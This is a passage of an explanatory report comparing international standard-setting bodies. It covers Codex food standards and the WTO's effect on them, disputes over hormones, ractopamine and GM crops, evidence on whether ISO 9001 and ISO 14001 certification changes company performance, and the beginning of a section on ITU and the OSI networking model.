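Unlike ICH's guidelines, which had drug regulators behind them from the start, Codex standards had no such backing for their first three decades. That changed on 1 January 1995, when the WTO opened and its members began to use Codex texts as a benchmark for national food safety rules. The Codex commission kept writing the same kinds of text by the same procedure, so comparing the years before and after 1995 is close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition and leaves most others as they were.

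Comparing Codex before and after the WTO is an imperfect experiment. Most big food traders joined the WTO, so few countries can serve as a comparison group. Governments had been negotiating the new rules since 1986, so they had time to prepare. In 1996 British ministers also linked mad cow disease to human deaths, which would have made food safety contentious in Europe under any trade rules.

### How few governments accepted the standards

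In *Risk Management and the World Trading System*, the political scientist David Victor counted about 3,000 Codex standards in the late 1990s. Some define a food, such as canned peaches or natural mineral water. Others limit how much of a pesticide, animal drug or additive a food may contain. Codex also publishes codes of practice on subjects such as hygiene.

Scientists work out a residue limit from animal tests. In an invented example, the highest dose of a drug that has no effect on test animals is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing by a safety factor of 100 gives an acceptable intake for people of 0.01 mg per kilogram, or 0.6 mg a day for someone who weighs 60 kg. If that person eats half a kilogram of beef every day for life, the beef may contain up to 1.2 mg of the drug per kilogram.

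Before 1995, a Codex standard had no force in a country until the government notified Codex that it accepted the standard. A government could accept in full, accept with stated deviations, or promise only to let foods that met the standard circulate freely. Victor compiled the notifications up to 1993 for 138 countries and 163 standards that define foods.

| | Developing countries (114) | OECD countries (24) |
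|---|---|---|
| Possible acceptances | 18,582 | 3,912 |
| Actual acceptances | 2,175 (12%) | 559 (14%) |
| of which in full | 1,215 | 100 |
| of which with deviations | 228 | 252 |
| of which free circulation only | 732 | 207 |

Victor concluded that in rich countries Codex standards had followed national rules rather than shaped them. He wrote that nearly all of these countries' acceptances came with deviations, but his table shows that only 45% did. The table still supports his broader point, because rich countries accepted fewer than 3% of the standards in full.

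The standards may have had influence despite a low acceptance rate. Governments gained little by reporting acceptance to Codex, so some may have copied a standard into law without reporting it. The count also covers only formal adoption, so it does not show whether producers such as peach canneries followed the standards.

Codex kept the procedure for a decade after it had stopped serving its purpose. In 1995 the commission planned to revise it so that governments would report how they used the standards, but the committee responsible discussed this on and off for years without agreeing. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Report of the Twenty-Second Session of the Codex Committee on General Principles* (2005), many delegations said that countries had long since stopped using the procedure and that the WTO had made it irrelevant. Some delegations and Consumers International,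 a federation of consumer groups, wanted to keep a simpler version to monitor whether anyone used the standards. The committee recommended abolition, and the commission agreed in July 2005. Codex first surveyed its members on their use of its texts in 2022.

### What the WTO's food safety agreement changed

The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, covers national rules that protect people, animals and plants from disease and contamination. Article 3 requires WTO members to base these rules on international standards where such standards exist, and an annex names Codex as the source for food safety. A parallel agreement on technical barriers to trade covers most other product rules, and might one day include those for AI.

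| A country's rule | Its position under the SPS Agreement |
|---|---|
| Conforms to the Codex standard | Presumed lawful |
| Stricter than the Codex standard | Lawful if the country can justify it scientifically |
| Weaker than the Codex standard | Allowed in principle, if the country has taken account of the risks |
| No Codex standard exists | Lawful if the country can justify it scientifically |

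To justify its rule under Article 5, the country must base it on a risk assessment. The country may choose its own level of safety, but it may not restrict trade more than necessary to reach that level. It also may not demand far more safety from one product than from a comparable one if the difference is a disguised barrier to trade. When the science is incomplete, it may adopt a provisional rule, as long as it looks for better evidence and reviews the rule within a reasonable time.

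Enforcement also became stronger. Under the earlier trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the panel's report. In the WTO, a report stands unless every member agrees to reject it, and a country that does not comply may face retaliation.

Under the WTO, a standard adopted by the commission could be used against any WTO member, even one that had voted against it or had not accepted it. A Codex official told the WTO in November 1995 that the commission's decisions now had a "semi-binding effect" and that it was no longer a "gentlemen's club". *Changing the Codex* (Veggeland and Borgen 2002) explains that members who disliked a standard used to let it through out of courtesy, since they could ignore it afterwards.

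All these duties fall on governments. A WTO panel cannot order a farmer or a food company to do anything.

### The beef hormone dispute

Many American and Canadian ranchers give their cattle hormones to make them grow faster on less feed. The EU began restricting the practice in 1981, after several scandals over hormones in food, and by 1989 it was refusing beef from treated animals. The United States tried to challenge the ban under pre-WTO trade rules, but the EU blocked the challenge.

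Codex had limits for five of the six hormones ready for adoption. An expert committee of WHO and FAO had reviewed the evidence in 1988 and 1989 and found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. It thought numerical limits were unnecessary for the three natural hormones, because cattle make far more of them than the treatment adds. The commission had nevertheless declined to adopt the texts in 1991.

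The texts came back to the Codex Alimentarius Commission in July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect. The EU's members asked the commission to wait for a scientific conference they were planning. The motion to adjourn failed by 28 votes to 31. The commission's report lists the countries on each side, and half of the 28 were EU members. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the commission adopted the texts by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. If two of the 33 had switched sides, the vote would have been tied. The European Community's observer complained about the secrecy and said the decision cast doubt on the value of Codex's work.

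The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO in 1996. The panel ruled against the EU in August 1997 because the ban did not conform to the Codex standards, did not rest on a risk assessment, and was inconsistent with the EU's decision to let pig farmers use two growth-promoting feed additives that were at least as risky.

In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld only the finding on risk assessment. It reversed the finding on Codex because a measure can be "based on" a standard without conforming to it. It also reversed the finding on consistency, agreeing that the EU had treated similar risks differently without justification but seeing too little evidence of disguised protectionism. The ban failed because every adequate assessment had found proper use of the hormones safe. The EU argued that farmers might misuse them, but it had not assessed that risk.

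This makes the Codex vote look less important than it seemed in 1995. Codex had no standard for the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, yet the ban on it failed as well, because the EU had no valid risk assessment. The EU would probably have lost on all six hormones even if Codex had voted the other way. But the judges relied on reports from the same WHO and FAO experts who advise Codex, so the science behind the standards mattered a good deal even though the standards did not decide the case.

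The EU kept its ban. The European Commission's *WT/DS48* records that from 26 July 1999 the United States retaliated against European goods worth $116.8 million, and Canada against goods worth C$11.3 million. In 2003 the EU reissued the ban, backed by new scientific opinions. According to USTR's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*, the EU then complained in November 2004 that the United States should have stopped retaliating. A settlement in 2009 gave American ranchers a larger quota for untreated beef, and the extra tariffs ended soon afterwards. But the ban remained, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017) reported that the EU still admitted only a limited quantity of beef certified as hormone-free.

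European governments evidently thought the ban was worth the penalty. The retaliation fell mostly on other producers, such as the makers of Roquefort cheese, while European beef farmers stayed protected from cheaper imports, which made the ban easier to keep. Ranchers who wanted to sell in Europe had to raise some of their cattle without hormones, so they changed their practice to satisfy the EU's rule rather than the Codex standard.

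Victor reviewed this dispute and two others from the WTO's first four years, over Australian limits on salmon and Japanese rules on fumigating fruit. He concluded that international standards had "remarkably little impact" on national protection policies. Three disputes are a small sample, and exporters had picked cases they expected to win. Victor also cites evidence that some countries quietly dropped rules they could not defend. Food Safety Magazine reported that by 2020 WTO members had raised 505 concerns in the SPS committee about each other's measures, and had at least partly resolved more than half of them. Many of the concerns were about animal and plant diseases, for which Codex writes no standards.

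### The argument moves into the committees

If adopted standards can be used in a trade dispute, governments have a reason to fight over what Codex adopts. Klotz (2018) tested this in *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius* by hand-counting the delegates listed in the reports of more than 850 committee meetings between 1963 and 2015. These are his yearly averages.

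| | Before 1995 | After 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 74 | 144 |
| Government delegates | 974 | 2,449 |
| Non-governmental organisations taking part | 37 | 76 |
| Their delegates | 103 | 366 |

The number of countries sending delegates roughly doubled, and the average country's delegates rose from about 13 a year to 17. Most of the non-governmental organisations taking part are industry associations. One association of pesticide makers sent an average of ten people to the committee on pesticide residues, more than any government did.

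Klotz called these results preliminary, and they do not isolate the WTO's effect. Any steady rise from 1963 to 2015 would produce a higher average in the later period. Attendance at several committees was already climbing during the trade negotiations, perhaps in anticipation of the WTO or perhaps because of an unrelated trend. Two of his other measures offer less support for a WTO effect. He had expected powerful exporters to become more central to the network of committees as a whole, but the network's centralisation hardly changed. Codex also did not adopt new standards any faster after 1995, though it amended old ones more often from the early 2000s.

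Veggeland and Borgen studied the delegates' arguments. They attended the April 2001 meeting of the Committee on General Principles as observers in the Norwegian delegation, and interviewed officials from several governments, the WTO and WHO. They chose this committee partly as a hard test. It writes general rules for all of Codex, so trade interests should show up less there than in a committee on a product such as chocolate, which Switzerland chairs.

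Members at the meeting were drafting principles for risk analysis, and they split the same way on each main dispute. The United States and the Cairns Group, 18 farm exporters that campaign for freer trade, wanted tight definitions that would leave importing countries little discretion. The EU wanted room for precaution when the science is uncertain, and for "other legitimate factors" such as animal welfare. Veggeland and Borgen saw the same sides as in the WTO's farm talks, and concluded that members were arguing from their trade interests. The EU eventually lost when the commission adopted risk-analysis principles for governments in July 2007 without the precautionary principle, as NutraIngredients' *Precautionary principle left out by Codex* (2007) reported.

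The pattern is clear, but it has more than one explanation. European voters had just lived through mad cow disease, and their governments may have believed in precaution as well as benefited from it. Veggeland and Borgen inferred each country's interests from its position in the WTO, so their method cannot separate conviction from self-interest.

Their evidence on who attended is also weaker than they suggest. They report that diplomats and officials from trade, finance and foreign ministries made up the majority of national delegates in 2000 and 2001. But by their own count, these officials were 41 out of 193 in 2001, or 21%, compared with ten out of 62, or 16%, in 1989. Their number grew about fourfold while attendance by everyone else grew about threefold.

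Europeans sometimes won. In 1997 the commission voted by a narrow majority to adopt a worldwide standard that requires natural mineral water to be bottled at its source and bans treating it with antimicrobial agents. European companies already worked that way, while many American and Japanese companies moved their water by pipe or truck before bottling it. Victor saw little safety justification for the rule.

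The closest fight was in July 2012 over ractopamine, a drug that farmers feed to pigs and cattle in the weeks before slaughter to produce leaner meat. The WHO and FAO experts had proposed residue limits years earlier, but the commission had repeatedly failed to agree on them. The EU, China and Russia opposed the limits, while the United States, Canada and Brazil, which export a lot of meat, supported them. European food safety scientists objected that the main human evidence came from a study of only six men. The commission adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67.

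The opponents kept their bans. Taiwan did relax its rules for beef a few weeks after the vote, although the United States had been pressing it to do so for years and had held up trade talks over the issue. In the United States, the pork companies Smithfield, JBS and Tyson had all decided by early 2020 to give up pigs raised on ractopamine, mainly to sell to China, which still banned the drug despite the Codex standard.

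### A common method for genetically modified food

Codex did agree on standards for genetically modified food, even though genetically modified crops divided roughly the same countries. A task force chaired by Japan began work in 2000. In July 2003 the commission adopted by consensus the task force's principles for analysing the risks of food from modern biotechnology and its guidelines for assessing food from modified plants and microorganisms.

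The method is comparative because the usual tests do not work well on whole foods. Researchers often test a pesticide by giving rats a hundred times the human dose, which they cannot do with maize because a rat cannot eat that much more than its normal diet. Assessors therefore compare the crop with its conventional version, which people have long eaten safely, and look for differences that might matter.

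Assessors first examine the inserted DNA and its source, then any new protein the plant makes. To check whether the protein is toxic, they compare it with known toxins and see whether heat and digestion break it down. If the protein has no history of being eaten safely, they may also test it on animals.

No single test can rule out an allergy, so the assessors combine several kinds of evidence. They ask whether the gene came from a food that causes allergies and whether the protein survives stomach enzymes. They also compare the protein's amino acid sequence with those of known allergens. A match of more than 35% over a stretch of 80 amino acids is a warning sign, and the protein is then tested against blood from people with the allergy.

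To compare composition, the company grows the modified crop beside its conventional counterpart at several sites and measures nutrients and natural toxins in both. If it tests 60 substances at the usual 5% level, it should expect about three "significant" differences by chance, even if the two crops are identical. The assessors therefore also check whether a difference falls outside the range found in ordinary varieties.

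Regulators in Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and the EU all take a similar approach, and a company that wants to sell the same soybean in many countries can reuse most of its data. But Codex largely wrote down what leading regulators already did. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had published the idea of comparing new foods with old ones in 1993. In 1996, seven years before the Codex guidelines, researchers reported that a soybean containing a Brazil nut protein reacted with blood from people with nut allergies, and its developer dropped the project. Codex probably made more difference to countries that had no system of their own and could adopt a finished one.

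The evidence for convergence comes mainly from regulators' published guidance. Comparing the dossiers companies submitted before and after 2003 would provide better evidence. The requirements also differ. Since 2013 the EU has generally required a 90-day feeding study in rats for each new modification, whereas Codex lets assessors decide whether one is needed. In the United States, consultation with the FDA is formally voluntary, although developers almost always go through it.

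Countries that agreed on how to assess genetically modified crops still disagreed about whether to approve them. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003 that the EU had stopped approving such crops, and in 2006 a panel found that the EU had unduly delayed its decisions. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe. The EU later approved many of them for import, but for most of the following two decades its farmers could grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize. Member states often failed to reach the majority needed to approve or reject a crop, even when the EU's scientists had found it as safe as its conventional counterpart.

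Delays in approving genetically modified crops can be expensive for companies and farmers. The seed company Syngenta began selling a modified maize to American farmers before China had approved it, and in late 2013 China started turning away shipments that contained it. China approved the maize a year later, but American farmers and grain traders had already lost sales. Syngenta eventually agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle their claims.

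Labelling rules for genetically modified food also continued to differ between the EU and the United States. The EU requires a label if more than 0.9% of an ingredient comes from a modified crop, even if none of the altered DNA survives processing. The United States had no national requirement until 2022, and its threshold is 5%. Codex's labelling committee argued about the subject for nearly two decades. In 2011 it settled for a list of existing Codex texts that might be relevant, and took no position on whether countries should require labels.

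Incentives explain much of this. Regulators everywhere want to know whether a food is poisonous, and companies would rather do one set of tests than ten, so choosing a method was mostly a coordination problem. But a label can cost an exporter sales, and many of the people who want labels object to the technology for reasons that a toxicity test cannot address, so no wording in a Codex text would have satisfied both sides.

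### Meat grown from cells

Codex is at an earlier stage with cell-cultured food, which companies make by growing animal cells in tanks. Singapore approved a cultured chicken product in 2020 and the United States followed in 2023, both without any Codex guidance to copy. In 2023 an expert report published by FAO and WHO listed 53 potential hazards, most of them familiar from ordinary food production, such as bacterial contamination.

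In 2025 Codex's committee on food additives considered a proposal for guidelines on the liquid in which cultivated meat cells grow. The liquid contains nutrients and growth-promoting substances, some of which may remain in the food. Companies and regulators both need a way to test these ingredients, which makes this the kind of question on which the modified-food task force succeeded. Whether to allow cultivated meat at all is already a separate dispute. Italy banned it in 2023, and Florida and Alabama did so in 2024, partly to protect livestock farmers.

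### Exporters and producers at home

Most of the evidence on Codex concerns governments. Victor found no sign that the SPS Agreement had lowered strict national rules to the Codex level, as its critics had feared. He thought Codex had little influence in general, and that the main exceptions were countries, mostly poor ones, without elaborate rules of their own. In those countries, the standards filled gaps and raised the level of protection.

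Codex's best example of a benefit to exporters is Brazilian maize. Mould on maize can produce toxins called fumonisins, and in 2003 Codex issued a code of practice for keeping such toxins out of cereals. According to a joint brochure by the world animal health body, Codex and the international plant protection treaty (WOAH, 2025), applying the code reduced fumonisin levels in Brazil, and this "corresponded with" a roughly fourfold increase in maize exports. Better drying and storage plausibly made the maize easier to sell, but Brazilian farmers were also planting much more maize as a second crop each year, and demand abroad was growing. The brochure has no comparison with exporters who ignored the code, and its publishers want to show that their standards work.

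Exporters also have to meet any extra conditions that importing countries set. ABC News' *European Union halts imports of Brazilian goods including beef* (2026) reported that Brazilian meat companies were scrambling to respond in September 2026 after the EU suspended imports over the use of antibiotics in livestock. A company that wants to keep selling to the EU will study the EU's rules before Codex's.

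Very little evidence covers producers who sell only at home. The SPS Agreement gives their governments hardly any reason to regulate them, because foreign exporters complain about rules that are too strict. None of the disputes that Victor reviewed concerned a rule weaker than the international standard. A government can therefore inspect exported maize and neglect the maize sold in village markets without drawing a WTO complaint.

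Codex's recent surveys do not fill this gap. The response rate rose from 52% in 2022 to 69% in 2023, but the surveys rely on governments to report how they use the texts, and governments may overstate their use.

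## ISO: quality and environmental management certificates

ISO's two best-known standards, ISO 9001 on quality and ISO 14001 on the environment, are management-system standards. They cover how an organisation runs its processes but set no level of performance for its products, unlike a Codex limit, which caps how much of a chemical a food may contain. Companies hold more than two million certificates to the two standards, and researchers have studied for decades whether the certificates change anything.

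### What the two standards require

ISO first published ISO 9001 in 1987. It launched the latest edition in September 2026 (Wright, 2026, *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard for a new era*). A company that follows the standard works out what its customers and the law require of its products, documents how it will meet those requirements, and keeps records to show that it did. It checks products before release and audits its own processes at planned intervals. When something goes wrong, it has to look for the cause and act to keep the fault from recurring.

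If a maker of door hinges sets itself a limit of one defective hinge in 100 and finds three, it must investigate. A rival that set its limit at five in 100 and also finds three has met its target. Both can hold the certificate, and the company with the looser limit has less work to do. The certificate mainly shows that a company makes its products consistently, although under the standard the company must also meet legal requirements and monitor customer satisfaction.

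ISO 14001, launched in 1996, applies the same approach to pollution, waste and the use of resources. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash 2005) reports that a plant seeking a certificate must review its environmental practices, carry out an action plan, assign responsibility to named people and have a way of correcting problems. Its managers commit to obeying environmental law, but they can keep the certificate without showing that the plant's record has improved. Around 2000, setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per plant.

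Each company chooses its own objectives, so it also largely chooses how far the standard requires it to depart from what it would have done anyway, which Downs and colleagues call depth.

### From ISO to a certificate

ISO does not certify anyone (ISO, 2017). A company hires a certifier, such as SGS or TÜV, which sends auditors to look at the company's documents, interview staff and watch some of the work. If the auditors are satisfied, the certifier issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. An accreditation body, usually one per country, checks that the certifier is competent. The accreditation bodies check each other through an international association, so that a buyer in Canada can trust a certificate from Malaysia. That association was the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) until Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI)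 took over its work.

DQS (2026) announced that in August 2026 it became the first certifier in Germany accredited for the new edition of ISO 14001, which came out in April.

Most of the money in this chain comes from the company being certified, which buys a copy of the standard from ISO or its national member and pays the certifier for the audits. The certifier pays the accreditation body to assess it, and the accreditation body pays a subscription to the international association. The customer who relies on the certificate pays none of these organizations directly.

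The ISO Survey counts the valid certificates issued by accredited certifiers each year. ISO distinguishes certificates from sites because one certificate can cover several factories or offices. According to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), ISO 9001 certificates covered 2.3 million sites at the end of 2024, and ISO 14001 certificates covered 1.2 million. Figures for earlier years are from previous surveys.

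| End of year | ISO 9001 certificates | ISO 14001 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,034,180 | 319,496 |
| 2016 | 1,106,356 | 346,189 |
| 2020 | 916,842 | 348,218 |
| 2024 | 1,474,118 | 676,232 |

These figures are a poor guide to trends. The ISO 9001 count for 2023 was 837,978, so the 2024 figure would imply growth of 76% in one year. ISO warned in its 2016 survey that totals fluctuate with how many certifiers take part and how many certificates they report. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) continues the series to the end of 2025.

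The survey also misses companies that use a standard without paying for an audit. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, an early article in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that many more organisations had built environmental systems on the ISO model than had registered them.

### Why companies want one

Companies often get certified because their customers want it. Potoski and Prakash note that Ford required its suppliers to get ISO 14001 certificates. ISO 9001 can also spread down a supply chain because a company that follows it has to control the quality of what it buys. The company can inspect its suppliers, but asking them for an ISO 9001 certificate is cheaper.

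Exports to Europe helped the standard spread early on. From the late 1980s, the European Community wrote product safety laws that let makers of certain goods, such as medical devices, use an audited quality system as part of their proof that a product was safe. The laws covered only some products, but many American exporters came to see the certificate as necessary for selling in the single market. Public procurement also encourages certification, because EU law lets public buyers ask bidders for such certificates, provided the buyers accept equivalent ones.

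In a 2025 survey of 861 users of standards, summarised in CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025*, respondents gave quality and safety as their main reasons for adopting standards in general. Regulation and suppliers' requirements were also important. The respondents were mostly European organisations and small or medium-sized firms, and people may prefer to say that they care about quality than that a customer made them adopt a standard.

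Some companies may also hope to impress regulators. Potoski and Prakash found that American plants with frequent inspections were more likely to get an ISO 14001 certificate. All nine environmental officials they interviewed saw the certificate as a sign of some commitment, though one said very few regulators would give a certified plant an "auto pass".

### Sales, jobs and survival

Certified companies are hard to study because of the selection problem, in which companies that were already well run are more likely to get certified. Suppose that half of 1,000 suppliers are well run, and that 400 of the well-run suppliers and 150 of the badly run ones get a certificate without changing anything. Of the 550 certified suppliers, 73% are well run, compared with 22% of the other 450. A researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that certification greatly improves management, even though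 it had no effect.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) tried to account for existing differences between companies by matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, sales and employment grew roughly a tenth more at the adopters, and average pay rose faster too. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

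Matching makes the groups alike in what the researchers can measure, such as industry and size, but not in their plans. A company that expects a large new contract has a reason to get certified and will probably grow whether or not the standard improves its work, while a company close to failure is unlikely to pay for an audit. This may explain much of the large difference in survival.

An earlier study, Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005), followed the finances of listed American manufacturers from 1987 to 1997. It compared each certified firm with uncertified firms in the same industry that had been of similar size or profitability before it was certified. The certified firms did better afterwards, but how much better and how soon depended on which firms they were compared with.

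Neither study measured product quality. If customers insist on a certificate, a company that gets one will sell more even if its products are no better than before.

### Pollution

Pollution is easier to measure, at least in the United States, where large plants must report their toxic releases and regulators record violations. In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash used these records for 3,709 plants that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a plant as out of compliance with air pollution rules.

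To account for selection, they first estimated how likely each plant was to get certified, given its size, emissions, past violations, inspections, neighbourhood and state policies. They then estimated the effect of certification on compliance, adjusting for unmeasured factors that might influence both. They concluded that certification reduced the share of time plants spent out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

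The estimate is imprecise, since the paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about four days to 52. It also depends heavily on the adjustment, because the certified plants spent 11.4% of the time out of compliance and the others 12.5%, a difference of only four days a year. These averages are not quite consistent, since the paper also gives 11.4% for the whole sample. The model therefore implies that the certified plants would have done much worse than average without the certificate. That is possible, because plants with middling records were more likely to get certified than those that always or never complied.

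To separate the effect of certification from differences between the plants that seek it and those that don't, the main version of the model assumes that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by influencing its decision to get certified. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that American air rules mostly specify equipment and procedures rather than limit quantities. They report that the result holds without this assumption, but the model then relies on the statistical errors having a particular distribution. Regulators who thought well of ISO 14001 may also have been slower to list certified plants as violators.

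Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, turned to emissions, again correcting for selection. The "weak sword" is the standard's limited means of monitoring companies and punishing those that break their promises. In a sample of more than 3,000 American plants, those with certificates reduced their emissions more than those without. This finding is more relevant to the environment than the one on compliance, because a plant can obey every rule and still pollute heavily.

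Selection can also hide a real effect. Nemati and colleagues (2019) point out that a heavily polluting plant may get certified to reduce public pressure and inspections, which would make certified plants look dirty. A clean plant may have little left to cut. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2016) used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a plant gets certified but has no other connection with its pollution. Among American makers of transport equipment, it found a significant reduction in toxic releases for the top 10% of polluters. If certification has an effect, one would expect to see it in those plants, because they had the most to cut.

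All these studies compare plants that have a certificate with plants that don't. According to *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements*, the vast majority of facilities that adopt all or part of an environmental management system never have an outsider certify it. Some of the uncertified plants therefore probably followed much the same practices as the certified ones, so the studies may understate what those practices achieve.

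In a 2011 study, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann measured how thoroughly certified plants applied ISO 14001 in practice. Certified plants as a whole did not have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Only those that applied the standard well did. Selection could explain part of this result too, because managers who care about pollution will probably both apply the standard properly and cut emissions for other reasons. But the result is the most direct evidence of paper adoption, since even the plants that applied the standard poorly had passed an audit.

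It does not flatly contradict Potoski and Prakash. If a third of certified plants cut their emissions by 15% and the rest made no cuts, the average cut would be 5%, which might be detectable in a large study but not in a small one.

Other researchers have compared whole countries. Potoski and Prakash's *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution* used data from 1991 to 2005 and found that, across 138 countries, 1% more ISO 14001 certificates was associated with 0.064% lower sulphur dioxide emissions. On that estimate, doubling the certificates would be associated with a fall of about 4%. They found no significant relationship for water pollution in 72 countries. They had expected a weaker result there because water pollution is less visible, so campaigners and regulators pay it less attention.

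The largest recent study, by the Standards Council of Canada, found that a 1% higher number of ISO 14001 certificates was associated with 0.14% lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes the study as preliminary. An ISO press release, carried in FictionTalk's *New global research highlights significant environmental benefit of ISO 14001* (2026), says the data covered 83 countries from 1999 to 2022 and calls the correlation "strong and statistically solid".

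It is hard to believe that each 1% increase in certificates cuts emissions intensity by 0.14%, though the correlation may be solid. The number of certificates worldwide rose from about 36,000 in 2001 to 676,000 in 2024. With an effect of that size, certificates alone would have reduced emissions intensity by about a third, leaving very little for cleaner fuels, more efficient machines and the shift from industry to services to explain. The Standards Council of Canada is ISO's Canadian member and accredits certifiers, so it has an interest in the result.

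A 2020 meta-analysis by Erauskin-Tolosa and colleagues pooled earlier studies of ISO 14001 and a similar EU scheme and found that, on average, adoption was associated with better environmental performance. Pooling makes an estimate more precise but does not remove a bias that most of the studies share.

### The argument over paper adoption

Critics of certification object first that companies pay the certifiers that audit them. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. This business matters to certifiers such as the Swiss firm SQS, which earns most of its turnover from ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and a standard on workplace safety, according to its *Course of business 2025*. Certifiers also usually agree the date of a visit well in advance, which gives a company time to update its records and tell staff what to say.

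As safeguards, a certifier may not audit a system it recently helped to design, and an accreditation body can observe the certifier's audits and suspend its accreditation. But the accreditation body gets part of its income from certifiers' fees, so it has the same conflict of interest as the certifiers.

The worst failures have come from audits of labour conditions, which follow a similar model. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. A few weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a private labour standard that covers fire safety. This single case doesn't show how often such audits fail.

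An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat isolated the effect of payment more cleanly. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 industrial plants, which by law had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment may not explain the whole effect. These were also not ISO audits, but the auditors whom plants hired and paid had the same reason to please them as an ISO certifier has to please its clients.

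Defenders of certification can accept much of this and still argue that certificates help buyers choose suppliers. In the example of the 1,000 suppliers, certification changed nobody's behaviour, yet a buyer who chose a certified supplier had a 73% chance of getting a well-run one, compared with 50% for a random choice. A buyer on another continent, who can't easily visit a supplier or ask around locally, may have little other information.

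Ann Terlaak and Andrew King found this pattern in 2006 among American factories with ISO 9000 certificates. The factories grew faster after certification, and improvements in their operations did not account for the growth. The effect was larger in industries where buyers had more trouble finding out about suppliers. This suggests that buyers were responding to the certificate as a signal, which supports its value to them but weakens the case that it makes factories better.

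A certificate also becomes a weaker signal as more poor performers obtain it. If 350 of the badly run suppliers had certificates instead of 150, a certified supplier would be well run only 53% of the time, and the buyer would learn almost nothing. Potoski and Prakash similarly argue that a certificate no longer distinguishes anyone once every company has one. A certifier that passes one more weak applicant earns a fee, while all certificate holders share the loss of trust. ISO has nevertheless kept the model for newer subjects, including its management standard for AI.

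### A standard that nobody can certify

ISO deliberately chose not to make ISO 26000, its standard on social responsibility, a basis for certification. Industry, governments, trade unions, consumer groups and campaigners negotiated the text for five years before ISO published it in November 2010. It covers subjects including human rights, working conditions, fair dealing and the environment, and tells organisations what they "should" do, where ISO 9001 uses "shall". It also states that offering or claiming certification to it is a misuse of the standard. Many businesses did not want to pay for another audit, and some developing countries feared that rich buyers would turn a certificate into a new trade barrier.

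Because companies cannot be certified to ISO 26000, they have no incentive to get a certificate for show, but most of the reasons why ISO 9001 spread are also missing. Buyers cannot ask suppliers for a certificate as proof, and certifiers earn nothing by recommending the standard, so consultants, academics, business associations and national standards bodies promote it instead. A company can say that it follows ISO 26000 without anyone checking. The standard's effect on practice is harder to judge than that of ISO 14001, because researchers have no count of users comparable to the ISO Survey and no list of certified companies to compare with the rest. Standards bodies in Denmark and Austria have since written certifiable standards based on ISO 26000 for companies that want something to show their customers.

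## ITU: data networks, digital certificates and mobile telephony

ISO's management standards spread mainly because customers asked for certificates. ITU's standards mostly concern how machines connect, so companies have a reason to adopt a common standard even without outside pressure. But they tend to favour whichever standard people already use, which need not be the official one. In the 1980s ITU and ISO designed a full set of rules for computer networks, and governments told their agencies to buy products that followed it. Most of the world instead adopted a rival set, TCP/IP, which the internet still uses.

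### Open Systems Interconnection

In the 1970s, computers from IBM, Digital Equipment and Honeywell could not easily exchange data because each company had its own protocols, the rules for formatting and sending messages. In 1977 British representatives proposed that ISO write a common set. According to *OSI*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the historian Andrew Russell, they hoped to open the market to competitors of IBM and the telephone monopolies. ISO and ITU's standards committee, then called the CCITT, jointly published a reference model for Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) in 1984. It divides communication into seven layers, each of which relies on the one below.

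| Layer | Its job when someone sends an email |
|---|---|
| 7. Application | Handles the message as an email, with a sender and a recipient |
| 6. Presentation | Puts the text in a form that both computers can read |
| 5. Session | Opens and closes the exchange between the two computers |
| 4. Transport | Splits the message into pieces and resends any that go missing |
| 3. Network | Finds a route across the networks in between |
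| 2. Data link | Carries each piece over a single link and catches errors |
| 1. Physical | Turns the data into electrical, light or radio signals |

The receiving computer reverses these steps. Because each layer has its own job, an engineer can replace a copper cable with optical fibre without changing the email program. The layers also let the committees divide up the work.

Agreeing on the layers was easier than agreeing on the protocols within them. Telephone engineers wanted the network to set up a path before it carried any data, as for a phone call. Many computer scientists preferred to route each packet of data separately. The committees put both methods into OSI. Maathuis and Smit, in *The Battle Between Standards*, describe a similar compromise at the transport layer, which produced five classes of protocol. They quote a 1987 trade magazine article which said that fully checking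 one transport protocol would take 100 million tests. Because the committees had left these choices open, two companies could each follow OSI and still fail to connect.

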